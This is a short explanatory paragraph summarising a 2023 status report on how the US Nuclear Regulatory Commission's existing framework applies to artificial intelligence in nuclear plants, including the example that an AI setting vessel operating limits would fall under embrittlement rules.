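*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that the NRC's framework for US nuclear plants did not explicitly address AI, and that the plants used AI only for tasks unrelated to safety. General requirements still applied, depending on what a system did, so an AI model that set a vessel's operating limits would have to satisfy the existing embrittlement rules.
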